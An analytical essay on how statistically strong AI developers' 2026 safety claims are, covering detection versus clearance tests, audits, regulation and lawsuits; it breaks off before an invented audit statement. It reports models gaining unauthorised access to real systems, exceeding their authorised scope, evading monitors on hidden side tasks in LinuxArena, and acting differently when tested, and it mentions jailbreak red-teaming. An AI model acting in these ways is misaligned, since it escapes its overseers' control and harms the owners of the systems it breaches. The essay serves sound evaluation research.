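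A developer that wants to claim safety beyond the listed hazards has to argue that the list is long enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this explicitly. It examines eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers. A separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", addresses the pathways that are not among the eight.

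Anthropic deserves credit for stating this premise openly, so that readers can challenge it. But the evidence for it is mainly that knowledgeable people looked for further pathways and found none that seemed important. The power of that search is unknown, so its negative result has the same weakness as a clean report from a detection test.

Developers could roughly estimate that power with a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams list pathways without consulting each other. If each team finds eight and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 8 / 6, or about 10.7. Together the teams have found ten, so they have probably missed about one. If only four appear on both lists, the estimate is 16 and the teams have found 12, so they have probably missed about four. The estimate is likely to be too low, because teams with similar training overlook the same things.

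The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case similarly recommend that outsiders analyse the risk pathways themselves and compare the result with the developer's. This takes time that not every review allows. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about listing every hazard. They write that a safety case in aviation or nuclear power depends on the engineers having analysed all the hazards. Engineers can attempt this because they designed the system to a specification and can systematically trace how each part might fail. But AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a change in prompting, tools or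 fine-tuning can reveal more. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating their safety arguments as they discover new abilities and failures.

Engineers in older industries have overlooked hazards too, so the difference is partly one of degree. But unlike an aircraft, an AI model can gain a new ability when a user phrases a request differently.

### Working with an incomplete list

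Broad audits can catch some harms that nobody named beforehand. Evaluators read transcripts from many situations and flag anything harmful. If they find nothing in 3,000 independent transcripts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of harm of any kind. That bound covers only harms the reviewers would recognise, in situations like those they sampled. It also assumes that the model behaves normally in audits, and the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from an audit of this kind.

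Monitoring real use avoids part of that problem and can reveal harms that no evaluator thought of. Its weakness is delay. The letter from Casar's office describes an incident in April 2026 that went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its evaluation transcripts only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Monitoring can stop a steady run of small harms, but it offers little protection against a harm that is irreversible the first time.

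A safety margin can compensate for distorted tests if the evaluators know roughly how large the distortion is. Suppose they are confident that a model fails at most five times as often in real use as in tests. To show that its real failure rate is below 1%, they have to show that its rate in tests is below 0.2%, which takes 1,497 trials without a failure instead of 299. They can't choose a margin without a limit on the distortion, so the missing estimate for Mythos 5.2 matters more than the 43%. A margin in the listed categories also does little to protect against a hazard outside them.

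Developers can also revise their conclusions about one risk category when a surprise in another casts doubt on them. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

The easiest remedy is to claim less. A developer can name the categories it tested, give an upper limit on the failure rate in each under test conditions, and state how much the model's behaviour changed when it recognised a test. This claim leaves out the unlisted harms that may worry readers most, but the developer can support it with the tests it has run.

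## How developers word their safety claims

Developers usually give a separate verdict for each risk category and seldom claim outright that a model is safe in all of them. Their verdicts use phrases such as "not found", "does not cross the threshold" or "risk is low", which sound similar but place the burden of proof differently.

Anthropic's 2026 documents contain examples of nearly every kind of claim. The company releases each of its top models in two versions. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, for approved organisations, has fewer. Anthropic published the *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. The table also includes one claim from OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

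| Kind of verdict | Example | Null hypothesis | What an error rate would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | Anthropic had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 | Hazard absent | The testers' chance of finding such a jailbreak if one exists |
| Nothing found, with a rate | OpenAI's Astra exceeded its authorised target "in 0% of cases" | Not stated | The number of independent trials and a margin |
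| Below threshold, with reasons | Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Not stated | A rule that turns results into a verdict |
| Threshold not ruled out | Anthropic "conservatively treated" earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities | Hazard present | Nothing, since nobody has cleared the category |
| Safe overall | Safeguards let Anthropic "safely release" Fable 5 | Not stated | A tolerated level of harm and the chance that the safeguards fail |

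(A jailbreak is a way of getting around a model's safeguards. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.) Under Google's rule for accepting risk, discussed at the start, a "below threshold" verdict is enough for a "safe overall" verdict.

### Finding a hazard and failing to find one

OpenAI's "0%" comes from a test the company designed after the Hugging Face break-in. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards.

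Sol's result is a positive control because it shows that the test can reveal the behaviour. Astra's improvement is therefore hard to doubt, even if OpenAI ran only a few trials. If Astra's true failure rate were still 48%, the chance of no failures in 20 independent trials would be about two in a million.

Judging how low Astra's true rate is requires the number of trials, which OpenAI does not give alongside the percentage. With that number and a threshold set in advance, the same experiment could serve as a clearance test.

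Anthropic's statement about jailbreaks is harder to convert into an upper limit. One outside firm spent 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a working end-to-end exploit. For that many independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.05% on the success rate, but attackers who adapt to each answer have in effect run only one trial. A positive control would help here too. Anthropic could give the firm a model with a jailbreak Anthropic already knows about and check whether the firm finds it.

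Showing that a model has a dangerous capability takes much less statistical support than showing that it is safe, because one example is enough. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits.

In the same week, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cybersecurity tiers. A model in the upper tier can run cyber operations entirely on its own and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to the upper tier but added, "We have yet to see novel offensive capability." This "below threshold" verdict relies on a "nothing found" statement, so it is only as strong as the search. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so their verdicts do not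 show that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.1.

### Opposite burdens of proof in one system card

CB-1, the weapons threshold described at the start, concerns known weapons. A model meets CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

In the June card, Anthropic reversed the burden of proof for CB-1, saying that given Mythos 5's general strength, it would classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". In a clearance test, the hazard is also presumed present, but Anthropic does not define "compelling" with a significance level.

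Anthropic did not make the same presumption for CB-2. It listed the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, then the limitations it considered most disqualifying, and concluded that the model fell short. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Because the judgment was so close, Anthropic would probably have treated the model as having crossed the threshold if it had applied the CB-1 rule.

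Anthropic handles doubt in a third way in the September card. It tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range associated with the upper threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to doubt that the score shows a hazard, but they are not evidence that there is none. "Inconclusive" corresponds to the "undetermined" verdict described earlier, and the developer still has to decide which safeguards to apply.

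OpenAI also classifies models as a precaution. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did have working exploits for Astra's Critical rating. A reader who sees only the two ratings can't tell which one was a precaution.

Precautionary classification cannot produce a false clearance, and it takes little extra work if the developer has already built the safeguards. However, those safeguards can hinder legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless requests. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) quotes an OpenAI vice president's warning that Astra's safeguards may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". Developers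 therefore have a reason to keep testing even after they have assumed that a model is dangerous.

These mixed standards make the verdicts hard to combine into one claim. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 below its thresholds for new biological weapons, automated AI research and autonomous cyberattack. Doubts about separate verdicts add up, as shown earlier, but a reader can't calculate the total here because Anthropic described only the biology verdict as held "with some uncertainty" and didn't express that uncertainty as a number.

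### A biology verdict that rests on expert judgment

Some of the tests behind the CB-2 verdict have numerical benchmarks. In one, the model studies a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new sequences. Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 human specialists, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded the first benchmark, the 75th percentile of their scores. It also passed a benchmark for predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble correctly.

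Anthropic describes success on such tests as "necessary but insufficient" for the dangerous ability. A model that did badly would probably be below the threshold, so the tests could help to rule the ability out. They were not meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, so when a model does well, the decision depends on people's opinions of how it performs in longer exercises.

The benchmarks can also change. One test for CB-1 measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies. In June, "high concern" meant evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, it meant meeting all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method, which is much harder. The new wording may be a correction, and Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the results indicate working biology. But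 if a benchmark's definition changes between models, evaluators can't use it as the margin of a clearance test.

Anthropic's main exercise for CB-2 tests whether general biologists can match specialists when both have the model. In June, six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. Anthropic called this the strongest signal of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation. In September, with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, although the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario".

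The September exercise was too small to clear the model on its own. A clearance test would start from the hypothesis that the model puts generalists level with specialists, and would reject it if the specialists did clearly better. Five teams can finish with the two specialist teams in ten different pairs of places. If the groups were equally good, the specialists would take the top two places by luck one time in ten. Even the most reassuring ranking would have a p-value of 0.10, so no ranking could clear the model at the 5% level. (An analysis of the scores themselves might do better, but it would need assumptions about how scores vary between teams.)

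Anthropic also asked experts to rate how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4, but that is weak evidence if the panel is small. If one in five qualified experts would give a 4, there is a 51% chance that none of three experts would give one, and an 11% chance that none of ten would.

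Another problem with the red-teaming is that the experts mostly used an earlier version of the model, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Anthropic suspects that this version had more pronounced weaknesses than the final model. It bases its "below threshold" verdict mainly on those weaknesses, which include poor strategic judgment and a lack of new ideas. Anthropic observed similar weaknesses in the final model and says that the difference only modestly reduces its confidence.

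Mythos 5.1 may also have had too few resources in the automated tests. In the RNA task, Anthropic gave it two hours of tool use and one million tokens (small units of text). It improved on every measure in a second version, where it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from another model's earlier attempts. Part of the gain may have come from the reports, but Anthropic could easily afford to test how much. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the company's November models.

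In November, Anthropic again concluded that its new model was below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes results from two more team exercises. In one, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. In the other, about rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the less capable Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model judged novelty poorly.

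If the participants were a random sample of such biologists, the 95% confidence interval for their answers would run from 54% to 96% in the first exercise and from 62% to 98% in the second. These intervals estimate the share of such biologists who hold an opinion, not the probability that the CB-2 verdict is wrong. No rule connects that share to the threshold, so it is unclear whether even 16 out of 16 would have changed the verdict.

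The participants were also guessing about something that a comparison group could measure. Anthropic used one in a June trial, in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. If the model made no difference, the chance of all seven outranking all three would be 1 in 120. A similar trial could show how much the model helps biologists, but Anthropic would still have to decide how much help is too much.

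Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 verdict but criticises how Anthropic reached it. He writes that assessments near a threshold are "ultimately a function of vibes" and that Anthropic should say what kind of higher number would have triggered CB-2. He thinks the company usually makes good decisions this way and that one modest improvement is unlikely to have pushed the model over the threshold. He is less confident that the method will show in advance when a model does cross it. This criticism concerns the method's power, and his agreement with the current verdict does not answer it.

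Independent checking would help because so much depends on judgment. Anthropic had outside experts take part in the biology exercises for the September models, but the card contains no outside assessment of the CB-2 verdict.

### The dispute over automated research

Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's verdict on automated AI research. A model can meet the threshold either by replacing the company's research staff or by doubling the pace of progress.

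In September, Anthropic judged whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its researchers mainly from their experience of working with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them. It also used an internal test called CoBench, in which the model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and it counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model can't.

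This is close to a clearance test. It starts from the assumption that the model has the dangerous ability, sets a minimum score that such a model should reach, and rejects the assumption if the model scores lower. The weak point is the 85%, which is an expert judgment. The scores also don't track usefulness perfectly. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, possibly because it ended its investigations sooner, but Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

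Anthropic reported that it had not observed a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It conceded that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure a very recent acceleration. METR, which tested the model's research abilities before release, thought the model probably could not automate projects lasting several weeks, but noted that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

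Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz objects that only days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

Suppose the threshold is a factor of 2 and METR's range is treated as a rough confidence interval. A detection test would not reject "below 2", because the best estimate is 1.9. A clearance test would not reject "2 or more", because the range extends to 3. The verdict should therefore be "undetermined". The estimate makes an unqualified "not crossed" hard to defend, though it does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold, since METR and Anthropic may not be measuring quite the same thing.

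### What a revised verdict shows

When Anthropic published the June card, its summary described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Sixteen days later the company corrected this to "very low", to match the detailed section. In August it raised its assessment of the risk to "low", and it kept that rating in September. The label in the summaries therefore changed twice in under three months, first to correct an error and then because the assessment had changed. If each label had come with a range of probabilities, the error would have been easier to notice.

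The August change matters more. The cybersecurity incidents mentioned in the previous section prompted it, and Anthropic made it even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Anthropic had learned that it knew less than it thought about the models it had already assessed, though those models had not become more dangerous over the summer.

Some of the relevant evidence may already have existed in June. The April incident described in the letter from Representative Casar's office had happened, but nobody had noticed it. The June verdict had relied partly on the premise about power, in this case the assumption that somebody would notice such an incident, and that assumption failed.

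The failure casts some doubt on every verdict that depends on the same monitoring, not just the one Anthropic revised. One revision is not enough evidence to show that Anthropic's verdicts are usually too optimistic. The company deserves credit for raising the rating when its own arguments supported a lower one.

A public record of verdicts and revisions would give the closest thing to an error rate for expert judgment. If a developer published 20 "below threshold" verdicts and later withdrew two, the observed error rate would be 10%, with a 95% upper limit of about 28% assuming the verdicts were independent. The true rate could be higher still, because undiscovered errors would not be counted.

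The September alignment assessment also relies on a comparison with an older model. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without being caught by a monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. Mythos Preview, released in April, succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, but against the weaker monitor then in use. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not "significantly more capable of undermining our current levels of oversight" than the old one.

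This is a non-inferiority claim without a margin. With a margin of ten percentage points, the observed difference would be acceptable in both settings, but with a margin of five, it would be too large in the setting without extended reasoning. The comparison would also need a confidence interval, because the true difference could be larger than the observed one.

### Moving away from yes-or-no thresholds

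Under its 2026 scaling policy, Anthropic puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the June card, it called that question "less load-bearing" for its assessment of risk. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the overall risk from all its models, taking safeguards into account. If it has already put the necessary safeguards in place, it may spend less time deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

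A yes-or-no verdict makes a model just below the threshold look harmless, and may tempt a developer to argue that a borderline model falls below it. Anthropic restricted access to Fable 5's advanced biology abilities even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. It also described the remaining risk in more detail than any threshold verdict could. For example, it warned that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, such as by stealing its weights.

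The disadvantage of "low risk" is that it is harder to prove wrong. If Anthropic says that a model cannot replace a world-leading specialist, one convincing demonstration can refute the claim. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with low or very low risk, but also with higher risk. A threshold can also commit a developer to specific safeguards before the developer knows which models will cross it, while an overall assessment leaves more room to decide afterwards. Developers could avoid much of this trade-off by publishing both a three-way verdict on each threshold and a numerical range for the remaining risk.

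However, ability thresholds are already becoming less important in decisions to release the most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and self-improvement. OpenAI released the model even though these ratings put it at or above the High threshold in all three of the company's tracked categories. Anthropic likewise says Fable 5.2 is available to all users because of its safeguards, not because it lacks dangerous abilities.

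The question for such a model is how often its safeguards fail, and a clean test result can mislead. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that every version with the full production safeguards refused requests to evade DNA screening. But when OpenAI switched off the separate filters around an early version, the model itself rarely refused, a failure that the filters had been hiding.

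OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Evaluators who had tested only the complete system would have reported no failures before or after the update.

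## How auditors, regulators and courts treat such claims

SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI let it test the model with the filters switched off. An evaluator with access only to the finished product would have had to word its conclusion more cautiously. Accountants have long had formal rules for such caution, while AI evaluators and regulators are still developing theirs.

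### Limited and reasonable assurance

When accountants check something other than a company's past finances, such as its carbon emissions, they often follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to give an opinion, for example that the emissions figures are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong. An earlier text of the standard, *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, calls the first kind of conclusion a "positive form" and the second a negative form.

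These conclusions closely resemble the results of hypothesis tests, although the comparison isn't in the standard. Limited assurance is like failing to reject the null hypothesis in a detection test, because the auditor looked for a problem and found none. Reasonable assurance is like rejecting the null hypothesis in a clearance test, because the auditor began with the possibility of a serious error and collected enough evidence to dismiss it. Materiality serves as the margin, since the auditor disregards errors too small to affect anyone's decisions.

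However, both levels of assurance limit the risk of a false clearance. The standard calls this "engagement risk" and defines it as the risk of an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. The auditor accepts more of this risk for limited assurance, but still has to plan enough work for the result to be meaningful and investigate further if something looks wrong. A detection test has no such minimum, because its significance level limits only false alarms.

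The assurance levels also have no numbers attached. For reasonable assurance, the auditor uses professional judgment to decide when the risk is acceptably low, rather than a set figure such as 95% confidence.

A third difference is that auditors usually give an opinion on a statement, which they check against agreed criteria. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a system card accurately describes a developer's tests even if the tests were too weak to reveal a hazard. Readers who saw only "independently assured" might think the auditor had found the model safe.

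When assurance is limited, the sample reports in IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) include a summary of the auditor's work. Readers need that summary because "nothing came to our attention" means little unless they know how hard the auditor looked. AI evaluators could usefully adopt a similar rule and state the statistical power of their tests.

If auditors can't get evidence on some matter, their standard options are to give a qualified conclusion that excludes it or to decline to give any conclusion. Either option resembles an "undetermined" verdict and stops a company from presenting missing evidence as a clean result.

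*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal published in January 2026, adapts assurance levels to AI companies. Its "AI Assurance Levels" range from audits of a system over a limited time to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels would probably give an audit more power to find problems, but a level is not an error rate, so two audits at the same level could have very different chances of missing a biology hazard.

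Auditors also need a clear claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk "that can be cleanly verified or falsified". Accountants have the same problem when a client has no suitable criteria, and under ISAE 3000 they should not normally accept the job. AI auditors can't always wait for such criteria, but they can ask a developer to put its thresholds in writing before they start.

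### How METR could agree with Anthropic and reject its evidence

An auditor can accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's misalignment section for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's July models was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

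These judgments are compatible because a misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it can also act covertly and get past the company's safeguards. In its report, Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop many of the remaining harms. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because they thought the models' capabilities were limited, and relied much less on the models' alignment or the safeguards.

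Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that it will cause one is then at most 2%, even if nobody knows whether the model is misaligned, so an evaluator can call the risk low and still judge misalignment "undetermined". If a later model has a 60% chance of being capable enough, the same reasoning shows only that the risk is at most 60%. To bring that limit back to 2%, the developer would have to show that the chance of both misalignment and failed safeguards is about one in thirty.

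METR's agreement therefore applies to the models it reviewed and gives little reassurance about stronger ones. Anthropic also acknowledges in its list of limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. If they do, METR's main reason for agreeing no longer holds.

METR had criticized the alignment evidence before. In its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning its power to detect a problem. Two months later, METR (2026) judged that a separate February report, on Anthropic's overall risks, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

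METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave another split verdict in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are again consistent, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. But a reader who knew only that METR "agreed the risk was low" would not know that the models may have crossed the threshold.

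METR had access to the private version of the report and could see how Anthropic had simplified its evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

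The private wording was close to an "undetermined" verdict, while the public wording was close to a clearance.

### Access, redactions and partial scope

Developers have begun to give outside evaluators much deeper access. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and desks in its offices. OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The terms differ, and so do those of METR's recent reviews:

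| Work | What the evaluators can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | The private Risk Report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
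| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require some redactions |
| Four embedded assessors at OpenAI | Material within each assessor's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also emphasises the lack of a veto, which matters for statistical reasons. If a developer commissions ten independent assessments of a hazardous model, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A developer that can suppress unfavourable reports could then publish only the mistaken ones.

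Redactions cause less bias if readers know about them, but they still make the findings hard to check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers can therefore rely on METR's judgment, but they can't estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

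Deeper access can let an evaluator conclude more. METR ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), this access let METR bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But the pilot covered only "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate without its permission or control. METR's bound is therefore not evidence about whether the same companies' models can help make biological weapons.

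An auditor who covers three of ten categories can't support a claim about all ten, however good the three tests are. If each category has an independent 10% chance of containing a hazard, perfect results in three categories leave only a 48% chance that the other seven are all safe. Several auditors can support a joint claim if their scopes cover every category and they test the same version of the model. Each can use the full 5% significance level, as in any intersection-union test. But the joint claim is unsupported if any auditor reports only that it found no hazard.

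Preparing material for an auditor can also reveal gaps in what the developer has checked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

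Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity. Finding those four again is a positive control, but a small one. A scan that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the result does not show that the scan detects nearly all such incidents. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, and other kinds of incident might be harder to detect.

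Evaluators need competence and independence as well as access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Repeatable tests are especially valuable when the evidence is secret, because a second evaluator with the same access can check whether the first made a mistake.

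### What European and American rules require

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to distinguishing separate verdicts from a joint claim, because it requires developers who sign it to decide both whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

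For each risk, a signatory normally defines measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, which should allow for problems such as tests that fail to draw out the model's full abilities.

Like a clearance test, the code puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to judge the risk acceptable before going ahead. It calls for rigorous evaluations but sets no maximum chance of a false clearance and no minimum power. It also lets each signatory decide how large the margin is and how to combine separate risks into an overall judgment. Two developers could therefore both follow the code and have very different chances of approving a hazardous model.

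American commitments focus on who does the checking. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

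None of the announced terms includes an error rate, a minimum power or a margin. The standards due in January could add them, but standards for internal controls may deal mostly with procedures, such as who can approve a release. An audit of procedures can show that a company followed its rules without showing that the rules would detect a hazard. The timing is also awkward because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due.

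Regulators could require developers to state the error rate they used, the threshold, and the power of the test. They don't need to impose one error rate on every risk category, since a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model may be tolerable for fraud but far too high for biological weapons. Reporting these figures would take little work for developers who have them, and the requirement would reveal where they are missing.

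### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may decide what a developer's broader safety claims mean to the public. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Associated Press).

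The allegations include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide and violence. A longer Associated Press report, Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), adds that the states blame OpenAI for AI agents that hacked other companies. The states also say OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Idaho's complaint alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

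*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, as saying that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect". The states' allegations are unproven, and some may concern problems OpenAI has since fixed. The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

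Most of the alleged harms to users fall outside the three categories OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Even tests that made no errors in those categories would not show that ChatGPT gives safe medical advice. A parent who hears that a chatbot is "safe" is probably thinking about a child's conversations with it rather than its ability to automate AI research.

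Advertising law can also reverse the burden of proof. The US Federal Trade Commission has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Without one, the claim can be unlawful even if nobody proves it false. Courts in many states look to the commission's interpretations when they apply their states' consumer laws. If a court takes this approach, a test that found no hazard may not be a reasonable basis for advertising that "our model is safe".

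A developer could respond that "safe" is too vague to be a factual claim, or that no sensible customer takes it to mean free of all risk. These defences are harder to sustain if the developer says testing has shown the model is safe, since a court can ask which tests were run and what they showed. Advertising a narrower claim is less risky. A long list of exceptions elsewhere on the website might not help if the advertisement gives a different impression.

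### A model statement for a ten-category audit

An auditor could avoid most of these problems by reporting the test design alongside the verdicts. The following invented statement assumes that the 100 tasks in each category are independent and represent the ability being tested.

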